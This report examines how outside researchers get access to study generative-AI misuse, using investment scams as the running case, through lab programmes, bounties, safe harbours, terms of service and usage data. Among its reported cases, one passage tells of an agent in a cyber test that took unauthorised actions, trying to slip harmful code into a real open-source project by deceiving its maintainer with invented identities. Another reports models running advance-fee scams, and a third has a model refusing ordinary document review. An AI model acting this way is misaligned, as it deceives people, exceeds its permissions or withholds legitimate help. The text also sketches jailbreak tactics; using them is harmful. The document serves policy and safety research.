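# Structured access for outside researchers who study the misuse of generative AI

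## Misuse research and the access it depends on

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio, video or computer code in response to a request. The companies that develop and operate them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are commonly called labs. Misuse means that a person uses a model to cause harm or break the law, for example by having a chatbot write letters from a stockbroker who does not exist. A chatbot's own error, such as a wrong share price, is not misuse. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction, defining misuse to include deliberate use that may cause harm and attacks on AI systems themselves, but not malfunctions with no discernible person behind them.

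Academics, journalists, charities and independent experts study misuse from outside the labs. How much they can find out depends on what they can access, and different questions require different kinds of access.

### Three questions and the evidence each one needs

To find out whether someone can misuse a given model, researchers need access to the model so they can send it the requests a criminal might send and record the replies. To find out how often people misuse it, they need usage records, which are the prompts, outputs, account data and enforcement decisions that a lab stores. To find out whether the output reaches anyone, deceives them or costs them money, researchers study victims' reports and content found in the wild, meaning the messages, posts and websites that circulate outside the lab's systems.

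An answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, very few of a model's users may be criminals even if it writes a scam every time someone asks, and a gang that keeps asking may still get scams from a model that refuses nine requests in ten.

Most people use a model through a chat window, but researchers more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send prompts and collect replies, so that one person can run thousands of tests without typing them. The lab's safeguards are training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, filters that screen prompts and replies, and monitoring that lets the lab close an account. A jailbreak is a way of wording or staging a request to get past these safeguards, for instance by claiming that the harmful text is for a university study.

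*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, a tester can only send prompts and read replies. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access exposes everything and lets the tester retrain the model. One form of black-box access is especially important for studying misuse. The tester gets a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the lab has not trained to refuse, with the filters switched off. By comparing it with the public version, the tester can estimate how much protection comes from the safeguards and how much from the model being bad at the task.

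### The scam question

For example, a researcher might ask how often people use a chatbot to write investment-scam messages and whether its safeguards stop them. Investment scammers promise returns from a fake fund or trading platform and keep the deposits. The question covers the refusal rate (the share of scam requests that the model declines), prevalence (how much of the chatbot's use goes to such scams) and harm to victims.

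Refusal rates are the easiest part to measure, but they vary with the request. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent each of six models 40 prompts asking for phishing messages, which trick the recipient into handing over money or information. Claude and GPT-5 complied least. Each of the other four was at least 70% susceptible to one or more of the four styles of prompt. *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports less alarming results from more than 20,000 tests on 14 models. In those tests, 88.5% of responses gave a fraudster little to use directly. The few usable responses came almost entirely from open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, after someone had weakened or removed the safeguards.

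*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) then found that mainstream models would run a scam without a jailbreak. Squire, of the security company F-Secure, had ten recent models play a seller who offers free garden furniture and asks for the delivery fee in advance. The instructions never used the word "scam". Of 1,200 simulated conversations, 737 (61%) ended in payment. The wording probably explains much of the difference from the British result, since Squire's instructions read like ordinary selling, while the institute tested romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. The buyers in Squire's experiment were also models, so the 61% figure doesn't estimate how many people would pay. None of these studies set out to test investment scams.

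Squire's results also show how a refusal rate can mislead. Claude Opus 5.5 refused or warned the buyer in only 7 of its 120 conversations, so its refusal count is close to that of the models that took the money almost every time. But in 88 other conversations it dropped the advance fee and let the buyer pay on delivery. A GPT model that never refused also switched to payment on delivery in 29 of its 30 conversations with the most suspicious buyer, but it took payment from the easier buyers every time.

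Prevalence is harder for outsiders to measure, because the lab holds the records. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than others use it for scams. It also says that people use ChatGPT to spot and avoid scams millions of times a month. Taken literally, the two statements imply at least several hundred thousand scam uses a month. But OpenAI gave no count of scam uses and did not explain its method, so readers cannot tell whether a "use" is a message, a conversation or an account, or how the estimate treats scammers OpenAI failed to detect.

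The same records are very good evidence of how scammers work. OpenAI described banned networks that posed as investment firms, wrote biographies for invented experts and staged group chats among supposed investors. The scammers had these chats translated from Chinese in a single block. Testing the model would not have revealed this. Still, one lab sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that the people behind such activity may use different AI models at different points in their work.

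Researchers without usage records have tried counting cases reported in the press. Marchal and colleagues collected 191 cases of misuse that media and online sources reported between January 2023 and March 2024, and classed about 18% as scams and fraud. That figure is a share of reported misuse, not of all use. Impersonation was the most common tactic in the scam cases, and across the whole collection it relied mostly on cloned voices and faked video. Scam messages written by a chatbot are much harder for reporters to notice, so a count of this kind probably misses many of them. Marchal and colleagues also warned that covert operations may go unreported.

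Researchers can study harm through experiments or complaints. Heiding and Lermen ran an experiment, sending 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, of whom 12 (11%) clicked a link. Clicking a link does not necessarily lead to a loss, though, and the volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails, which may have made them warier. The trial also did not include emails written by people, so it cannot show how much difference the AI made.

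Complaints record real losses but give little information about the tool used. The FBI's internet crime report for 2025 had a section on AI for the first time, with 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion total that AARP, the American organisation for older people, took from the same report. But the AI figure covers complaints that "reported AI-related information", as ASIS International, an association of security professionals, described it. It therefore depends on victims noticing or guessing that AI was used, which is difficult because a fluent message from a chatbot looks like one written by a person.

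Labs are not much better placed than outside researchers to measure the harm from misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that ran investment and romance scams, which the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. The scammers' messages suggested hundreds of targets and mentioned individual victims who had lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not verify those losses and did not know the total. To trace one scam message from the prompt to the victim's loss, a researcher would need records from the lab, the messaging service, and either the victim or the bank.

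### Where structured access came from

Labs have reasons not to open all this to anyone who asks. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, named three risks in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024): the researcher could face legal liability, the company could lose trade secrets and misuse controls, and the people whose data the researcher sees could be exposed. It also noted that the access a researcher needs depends on the research question.

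Structured access is meant as a middle way between fully opening an AI system and keeping it closed. Toby Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, introduced the term for "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". The controls are meant to prevent the user from doing harm with the system, and from escaping that restriction by modifying the system or building a copy. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Approved users reached it through a web page or an API while the model stayed on a remote server, so OpenAI could monitor how people used it, change the rules and remove those who broke them. A developer that publishes a model's files loses these controls and cannot take the files back.

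Shevlane was writing mainly about how to release AI to users in general, but his scheme already covered outside researchers. A developer could give trusted researchers deeper access than the public gets, or it could run a researcher's own analysis tool on the model and return the results. Shevlane considered the objection that this concentrates power in the developer, who has a product to sell. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the terms and require developers to give outside researchers some minimum of access. This reply is sound as far as it goes, but it relies on institutions outside the lab, and where none of them sets the terms, the lab still decides who gets access.

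The next step was to ask researchers what they needed. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, read 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. They sorted access into five kinds:

- sampling, which means sending prompts and reading the replies;
- fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model;
- inspecting the model's internals;
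- modifying those internals;
- "meta" access to background material, such as training data, related models and facts about how the developer built the model.

Of the 37 papers by researchers at private firms, 26 studied models to which the researchers had internal access, compared with one of the 18 papers by academics. Ten of the other academic papers used models that anyone could download, and five used an API. Seven interviewees, all primarily academics, said that access largely determined which projects they took on. Eight interviewees complained of missing information about the models. In one published case, an author attributed a model's behaviour to a training method and later learned that the developer had not used it.

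Bucknall and Trager found that sampling alone was enough for much of the work on evaluating models, although one doctoral student said the API bills mounted up when a result had to be statistically sound. Cost is now less of a problem for simple tests; Squire's 1,200 conversations cost at most $18. Bucknall and Trager recommended that labs build "research APIs" that give more information about each model, keep old versions available so that others can repeat a test, and allow fine-tuning. The most sensitive access would go only to researchers who had earned more trust.

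Deeper access was still uncommon by January 2026. Charnock and colleagues reported that outside evaluators often had only black-box access and worked for days rather than weeks. The evaluation group Apollo Research and the UK's institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The 2023 scheme has a larger gap for misuse research. Its five kinds of access all concern the model and how its developer made it, and none covers what users do with it. A research API built as Bucknall and Trager proposed would help researchers measure the refusal rate but not the prevalence of misuse. Misuse research therefore needs a broader definition of structured access: access to a model or its data through a controlled channel, with conditions on who may use it and for what.

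### The main arrangements

In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) broke access down into what the developer opens, how, and to which groups. For outside researchers, it also matters who decides whether to grant access, and existing arrangements differ most on this point.

Some labs run research programmes that give selected researchers credits, early models or relaxed safeguards through the API. A safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects good-faith researchers from account bans or legal action. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online services, gives vetted researchers access to non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national authority called a Digital Services Coordinator vets the researchers, whose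 work must concern one of the society-wide "systemic risks" that the law lists. Under Article 22, these coordinators also accredit organisations as trusted flaggers, and online platforms must handle their notices of illegal content first. Researchers can also work without a lab's help, using ordinary accounts, public content, complaints and conversations that users volunteer.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What it opens | Which question it can answer |
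|---|---|---|---|
| Lab programme | The lab | The model, sometimes in an early version or with relaxed safeguards | Can the model be misused? (refusal rate) |
| Safe harbour | The lab, by promise, or lawmakers, by statute | Nothing new; it protects tests on models the researcher can already reach | Can the model be misused? (refusal rate) |
| Article 40 of the DSA | A Digital Services Coordinator | Non-public data held by designated platforms and search engines | What happens to the output on those services; how often misuse occurs, if the chatbot itself falls under the rule |
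| Trusted flagger | A Digital Services Coordinator | Priority for notices of illegal content; no lab data | What happens to the output, for the illegal content that the flagger finds |
| Collection without the lab's help | The researcher, within the law | The public model, content in the wild, complaints, volunteers' conversations | Can the model be misused; what happens to the output (harm); how often misuse occurs, among volunteers only |

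## Research programmes run by AI labs

AI labs offer outsiders four kinds of help, often grouped as "researcher access". Credits pay for the use of models that anyone can buy. Early access lets selected testers try a model before its release. Verification programmes relax some safeguards for users whose identity and work the lab has checked. Bounties pay people who find flaws. Researchers who study scam messages also need permission to generate them with a model, which few of these programmes give.

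### Credits for public models

OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 of API credits, valid for 12 months on any of its public models (*Researcher Access Program application*). It reviews applications every three months and then takes four to six weeks to issue the credits. It particularly wants to support researchers with little money or institutional backing. At the prices Squire paid, $1,000 would cover more than 60,000 simulated conversations.

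Anthropic's equivalent, the External Researcher Access Program, gives free credits for research on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), but no access to unreleased or experimental models. An early version, described in Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes*, required applicants to send links to their most relevant alignment research, which a criminologist who studies fraud is unlikely to have. Anthropic is more generous to scientists who use its models as a tool. In August 2026, it offered up to $50,000 in credits per project through its AI for Science programme.

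Researchers who win credits must still follow the lab's usage policy. OpenAI's application form lists "misuse potential" among its topics of interest and gives "How can systems like the API be misused?" as a sample question. The form also tells applicants that they remain bound by OpenAI's usage policies, which it sums up as rules to obey the law and not to harm anyone. A researcher could argue that testing whether a model refuses to write a scam message complies, since a message that nobody sends harms nobody, but OpenAI does not promise to accept that argument. If OpenAI suspends a researcher's account, the researcher has to appeal through the ordinary help centre.

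Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits generating content for scams or phishing, and it prohibits jailbreaking "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Acceptance into a credit scheme does not count as authorisation. On the help page for its science credits, Anthropic calls red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) crucial to AI safety, but it declines to exempt researchers who do it from the policy. Its staff will act whenever an organisation's prompts reach the company's "violation rate thresholds". Anthropic gives the same answer on the help page for its External Researcher Access Program.

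This rule causes the most trouble for the most systematic studies. An account that sends only scam requests has a violation rate close to 100%, and its records look much like a fraudster's. Anthropic may warn, slow down, limit or close such an account. If Anthropic restricts the account during a study, the researcher may mistake the restriction for a refusal by the model and so measure the refusal rate incorrectly.

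Publication is less of a problem. OpenAI asks applicants to read its sharing and publication policy first, and Anthropic's page on science credits lists no conditions on publishing.

### Early access to unreleased models

With early access, a researcher could test whether a new model writes better scams before it is released to the public. OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access in December 2024, when it was about to release its o3-mini model. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) allow participants to use the models only for safety research and forbid them to share their access, train another model on the replies or try to extract OpenAI's technology. OpenAI may read their prompts and the replies to enforce the terms, and may withdraw any feature without notice. The terms do not restrict publication, but OpenAI's general business terms also apply.

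Anthropic does not take open applications for access to its non-public models. It tells applicants for credits that it reserves these models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". Its Transparency Hub page on voluntary commitments lists three outside testers: two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates models.

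Even these partners cannot count on getting each new model. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the British institute would not get to test the two companies' latest models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said it was working to widen access to that model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

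OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to go further and give outside evaluators "employee level" access. The pilot that followed appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research, which is taking part, then complained that OpenAI had narrowed the four-month project. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might leave Apollo without a definite finding. The project examines whether models might act against their users and whether safeguards would detect it. It does not cover users who misuse models, so even full access would not have answered the scam question.

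Private agreements largely determine what early testers may publish. In comments on the mid-2026 online essay *Model access for third-parties*, an evaluator from METR wrote that its reports always state which version of a model it tested, but that its freedom to complain publicly about missing access would depend on its agreement with the lab. Another commenter thought evaluators had good reason to keep special access quiet, because other organisations would then pester the labs for the same. Secrecy may suit the labs and their partners, but readers of an evaluation need to know whether the safeguards were on, because a refusal rate means little otherwise.

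### Relaxed safeguards for verified users

Both companies now loosen safeguards for users they have vetted, which is close to what a misuse researcher needs. The published programmes cover cybersecurity and biology.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, has three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software. Individuals can apply, including independent researchers, and must show a government photo ID. Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
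- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on computer systems. It is for organisations only, with up to 75 users each, and applicants must supply evidence such as a testing accreditation.
- Specialized Access covers high-risk tests of systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

By default, members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

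OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* is similar. Individuals and organisations may apply for access to do defensive work on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. A more specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, requires further approval.

OpenAI's biology schemes are for organisations. Under the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, selected institutions that already have service agreements get fuller answers on "dual-use" topics, where the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons. The models still block anything associated with weaponisation, and OpenAI monitors the accounts closely. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is a separate scheme for OpenAI's mainline models, and its members must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend members without a refund, and they must cover its costs if a breach of the terms leads to a claim by a third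 party. For cybersecurity customers, OpenAI also removes the limits on liability in its standard agreement, which may make a university's lawyers hesitate to sign.

A researcher studying investment scams would get little from these programmes. Anthropic's cyber programme changes only the cyber safeguards. Its usage policy still applies in full, and any request with a stated malicious intent remains off limits. The permission rules also suit this research poorly. A company can authorise a mock phishing attack on its own staff, which might plausibly count as red-teaming. But investment scams target members of the public, not a system with an owner who could authorise the test.

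The gap follows from how the labs rank risks. Anthropic says it uses its compliance framework to assess the risks of cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Ordinary fraud does far more harm today than AI-assisted bioweapons do, but it is not the kind of catastrophe these frameworks are designed to prevent. Anthropic does include fraud in its red-teaming scenarios, and its staff work with outside experts to test its usage policy on topics that Anthropic chooses.

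### Bounties for safety flaws

Software companies have long paid bounties to outsiders who report security holes. AI labs now offer bounties for safety flaws too, and for some researchers these are the only programmes that permit jailbreaking. An invitation to attack a model's safeguards presumably counts as the prior authorisation that Anthropic's usage policy requires.

The largest rewards are for breaking the safeguards that block help with weapons. Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", one that consistently gets past the safeguards across many topics, if criminals could use it to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Invited participants attacked filters that Anthropic had not yet released. A successor programme began in May 2025, and Anthropic still listed bounties for its filters in July 2026. OpenAI similarly invited people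 with experience in red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk to find a single prompt that would make GPT-5 answer ten forbidden questions (*GPT-5 bio bug bounty*, 2025). It offered $25,000 to the first to succeed and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts (*GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program*, 2025).

OpenAI (2026) opened a broader Safety Bug Bounty to the public in March 2026. SecurityWeek reported that it runs on Bugcrowd, a platform for bug bounty programmes. OpenAI pays, for example, for reports of hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent (a model that acts on the user's behalf), if the attack works at least half the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI covers in occasional private contests.

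Someone who showed that ChatGPT writes investment scams on request would probably earn nothing from OpenAI's programme. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and it can fix them in a discrete step. A scam researcher might do better by reporting ways to evade account suspensions and bans, which the programme also accepts. Scam networks need accounts, so a way to restore banned ones would matter more to them than a clever prompt.

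Even a bounty that covered scams would be a poor way to measure how often a model refuses. That measurement requires a fixed set of requests and a record of every reply, but a contestant who finds a jailbreak can collect the reward without recording how many attempts failed. A bounty can also restrict publication. OpenAI placed all prompts, replies, findings and communications from its GPT-5 contest under a non-disclosure agreement, so participants could not publish them without its consent. A researcher should check another bounty's terms before starting.

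### Three levels of access, and the risks of each

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define "appropriate". In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues tried to define it with three access levels, AL1 to AL3. The levels combine the distinction between black-box, grey-box and white-box access with how much the lab tells evaluators about the model.

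| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the lab tells them, for example | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read replies, in some cases with refusal training removed and filters off (black-box) | Topics left out of the training data; a list of safeguards | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Also see word probabilities and some of the internals, and retrain the model on their own data (grey-box) | How the lab ran its own tests; how well its filters perform | A significant jump in capability |
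| AL3 | Inspect and change all the internals, and test the filters separately (white-box) | Full reports of internal tests, with transcripts of red-teaming | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues interpret the levels as matching three standards named in the code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They expect these standards to change. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, far more time than outside evaluators usually get.

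The helpful-only model is the most useful tool for a scam study, and a lab can already provide it at access level AL1. AL2 would add the lab's own figures for how well its filters perform, and AL3 would add transcripts of its internal tests, but no level covers usage records.

More access carries more risk for the lab, and labs justify restricting it mainly on security grounds. Charnock and colleagues give several examples. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. Someone who tests models for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Preventing these problems takes staff time, which labs may not have.

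Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, tried to sort these risks so that labs and evaluators could negotiate over them. Their report came out of a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, which consulted 39 experts from labs, evaluation groups, government and civil society. They listed seven risks:

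- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities;
- tampering with it;
- jailbreaks;
- accidental exposure;
- compromised passwords or keys;
- access that persists when it should have ended.

They then rated each risk for six types of access, from sending queries to using the lab's computing infrastructure. For each risk they proposed technical, procedural or contractual controls and assigned responsibility for them to the lab, the evaluator or both. The principles of giving people only the access they need and setting an end date are familiar from computer security.

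This is useful groundwork, because once a lab has named the risk it fears, it can specify the control that would satisfy it. The ratings deserve less weight, because they are indicative and rest on the judgement of workshop participants, some from the labs, and because Google supported the project. Hurel and colleagues also excluded open models and government testers from their scope.

In a recent case, the UK's AI Security Institute ran cyber tests with the internet connected and the lab's cyber safeguards off. In 10 of 122 runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, eWeek reported. One agent tried to add harmful code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to persuade the person who approves changes. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and said that failures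 in security controls had contributed to the incident. The case is a good argument for keeping such tests off the live internet, but it has little bearing on a study that only collects scam messages and never sends them.

Critics reply that labs could manage most of the risks. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, records of who did what, and interfaces that let evaluators run deep tests while the model stays on the lab's servers. They cautiously conclude that the benefits might outweigh the drawbacks. *Model access for third-parties* adds that outsiders will fall behind if lab staff keep the best models to themselves. Its author doubted that safeguards were a major obstacle, having seen no complaints from safety researchers. Several readers replied with complaints. One wrote that cyber safeguards had been a "huge issue" for their team's research. Another, who works on strategy,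 said that the model Claude Fable often refused while reviewing ordinary documents. These reports are anecdotal, but they come from the kind of people the programmes are meant to help.

On fraud, the critics have the stronger argument. Labs can reasonably fear that relaxed safeguards would spread knowledge of how to make a pathogen, but a persuasive letter from a fake stockbroker is much less sensitive. Criminals can already get one from an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, as the British institute's fraud tests found, so lending a vetted criminologist a helpful-only model would add very little risk. The cost of vetting applicants is a stronger objection. Anthropic cites the "sustainability" of a free, high-volume programme as its reason for refusing exemptions to red-teamers. But it already vets individuals for its cyber programme, with a target of two days, so vetting is clearly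 feasible when a lab considers it worthwhile.

### What has changed since 2024

For *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, which the Mozilla Foundation supported, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) examined researcher access at OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection and interviewed researchers. They found that developers acted as gatekeepers and could favour research that matched their own priorities or threatened their business less. Some developers subsidised API access. Few had adequate appeals for researchers whose accounts they had suspended, and none shared information about usage trends. Harrington and Vermeulen wanted governments to create an access programme run by an independent intermediary.

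The cyber and biology programmes have given vetted users more options, and OpenAI has a public safety bounty. The US government now also helps decide who can use some of the strongest models. Besides the joint reviews for Specialized Access, Anthropic is working with the government on a programme that will open its Mythos-class models to life scientists. The labs still choose whom to admit, and OpenAI still sends suspended researchers to the general help centre.

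The mapping did not cover Meta or xAI. Google and Meta were among the seven companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, but xAI was not. Harrington and Vermeulen record that these companies promised outside security testing before release and help for third parties who find and report vulnerabilities. A fraud researcher cannot learn from these promises which tests are allowed. Meta has published the files of its Llama models, which anyone can download and test without applying to a programme.

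The biggest change since 2024 has been in access to usage data. Credits, early access, relaxed safeguards and bounties give researchers access to the model, which can help them measure refusals but not the prevalence of misuse. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and METR, study how people use Claude (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). The company believes these were the first public, independent studies that outsiders had run on a lab's own usage data.

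Each group wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. Claude answered them for every conversation, and a tool called Anthropic Insights sorted the answers into categories. The researchers saw the categories and the share of conversations in each, but never the conversations themselves. Anthropic could review their work only for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people break its rules. Otherwise they were free to publish, even if the results embarrassed the company. These terms are better than those of most of the model-testing programmes.

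None of the three groups studied scams, but a future one could ask, for each conversation, whether the user was trying to write an investment-scam message. The result would be the first outside estimate of prevalence based on a lab's own records. It would probably be too low, for two reasons described in Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). The pilot excluded customers who use the API, and a gang that automates its messages would probably be among them. Anthropic also drops any category with too few conversations or accounts. If one conversation in 10,000 concerned investment scams, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 25, possibly from a handful of accounts, and Anthropic might drop the category. It plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially to protect privacy.

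Some errors would instead raise the estimate. Anthropic warns that the tool's descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", and that requiring Claude to name a problem in every conversation will exaggerate how often problems occur. The tool could put a charity worker who drafts a sample scam for a warning leaflet in the same category as a scammer. People outside the company could not check for such mistakes because they cannot read the conversations.

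The pilot would be less useful for studying whether safeguards work. Anthropic shared most of the categories that described misuse, but it altered or removed those that described how users got around its safeguards. These changes affected between 1.8% and 3.3% of the open-ended categories it reviewed in each study, and it told the researchers why it had made them. The reason is sensible, since a published list of working tricks would help scammers, but the researchers lost the evidence most relevant to how safeguards fail.

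Access to this data is still scarce. Anthropic chose the three groups for their expertise and its existing relationships with them. It found the pilot slow and expensive to run. As of August 2026, it was inviting expressions of interest while it worked out how many studies it could support.

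## Legal protection for testing without permission

A researcher who cannot get into a lab's programme, or does not want to depend on one, can test from an ordinary account. Studying investment scams this way means sending a chatbot hundreds of requests that the lab's terms forbid. The lab may close the account and, in principle, sue. A legal safe harbour protects good-faith researchers from legal action, and a technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension.

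A researcher may need a company to promise both that it won't cut off the researcher's account halfway through a study and that it won't sue or threaten legal action when the results come out, since neither promise covers the other risk. A company cannot protect anyone from prosecution, however, and this limit matters most when the material a test produces is itself illegal.

### The case for a safe harbour

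*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) drafts both promises for AI companies to adopt. In the legal one, a company would promise not to sue researchers under two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who breaks a technical lock on copyrighted work. The company would also waive any of its own terms that forbid the research.

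Under the technical promise, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would set up a transparent appeals process and restore any account it had restricted by mistake. It could not limit research merely because the results might be bad for business.

In return, researchers would accept duties already common in computer security. They would test only the systems the company had listed, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone and report flaws promptly. They would also keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, to give the company time to fix the flaw. This works well enough for a jailbreak, but a low refusal rate is harder to handle because there may be no single fault to fix and no clear moment when the company has dealt with it.

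The argument for these promises has six steps:

1. Very large numbers of people use generative AI, and it can cause serious harm, including fraud.
2. Outside researchers find flaws that the labs have missed. For example, they got past GPT-4's safeguards by writing to it in languages with little training data.
3. A lab's own tests and invited testers cannot replace this work, because the lab has an interest in the results and chooses who takes part.
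4. The labs' terms forbid much of the research, and labs enforce those terms by closing accounts.
5. The threat deters honest researchers, while criminals carry on exploiting the same flaws.
6. A promise that depends on good conduct would lift the threat without protecting criminals.

The evidence that labs close researchers' accounts is good, although much of it is anonymous. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, but they withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In the case they described, an artist was studying whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing work, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and opening a new account is difficult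 when the company has also blocked the researcher's credit card and email address.

The evidence on deterrence is weaker. It comes from informal discussions that Longpre and coauthors had among themselves and with colleagues, who described people choosing tamer topics, delaying their work or sharing findings only with close contacts. Longpre and coauthors acknowledge that this sample leaves out anyone whom the risk deterred entirely, so it may well understate the problem. But the paper gives no count of abandoned studies, and fear of suspension is hard to measure.

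The paper also has much better evidence of account suspensions than of lawsuits. Companies have threatened and sued security researchers, and OpenAI accused the New York Times of hacking when the newspaper used evidence from its own tests in a copyright case, but neither example involves a lab suing an academic over a safety study. Someone measuring refusals to write scams is therefore more likely to lose their account than to be sued, and would benefit more from the technical safe harbour than from the legal one.

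### What companies have promised

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven companies in early 2024. All seven had rules on acceptable use, but their protection for researchers was patchy.

| Company | Legal protection for researchers | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives some reason when it blocks a request | Offers an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, later extended to academic research on model safety | Yes | No | Yes |
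| Anthropic | Security research only | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security and privacy flaws only | No | No | No |
| Cohere | No safe harbour, but its policy allows stress tests if the tester reports harmful output immediately | No | No | No |
| Google | None | No | In general terms | No |
| Inflection | None | No | In general terms | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |

Security research here means looking for faults such as a way into someone else's account, so getting a chatbot to write a fraudulent investment pitch would not normally count. Anthropic and Meta also reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. This greatly weakens the promise of protection, since either company could withdraw it from a researcher whose findings were embarrassing.

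OpenAI is the only company reported in the paper to have changed its position. After seeing an early draft, it extended its safe harbour in January 2024 to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues thought this came closest to a full legal safe harbour, though they could not tell exactly which activities it covered. A university criminologist would have a reasonable claim to protection, but a journalist or consumer charity doing the same tests might not, because their work is not obviously academic.

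Some companies have since accepted a narrower commitment through the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Its signatories agree to give independent evaluators access to their models after release, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or for publishing their findings. Evaluators must meet conditions much like those in the 2024 proposal, such as following the company's procedure for reporting flaws and not deliberately disrupting the service. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains this commitment, and Meta refused to sign.

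The code protects against both lawsuits and suspensions, but it offers little to a researcher who has not asked permission, because the company selects the evaluators using criteria it publishes. Their work must also concern systemic risks. The code singles out the same four as Anthropic's compliance framework, and ordinary investment fraud is not among them.

### How ordinary terms affect research

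Most researchers still work under the same terms as everyone else. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, using Anthropic's as the baseline because they were the most extensive.

All five companies had some terms against fraud, deception or scams, and all five prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included getting around safeguards. Ordinary users lose nothing by obeying these rules, but researchers who obey them cannot find out whether the safeguards work. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the terms would prohibit research into breaching safeguards, whether or not the researcher called it red-teaming.

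Other clauses cause trouble for studies that involve no jailbreak at all:

- Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek restrict the use of a chatbot to impersonate a human. This could stop someone from repeating Squire's garden-furniture experiment with human buyers who do not know that the seller is a machine.
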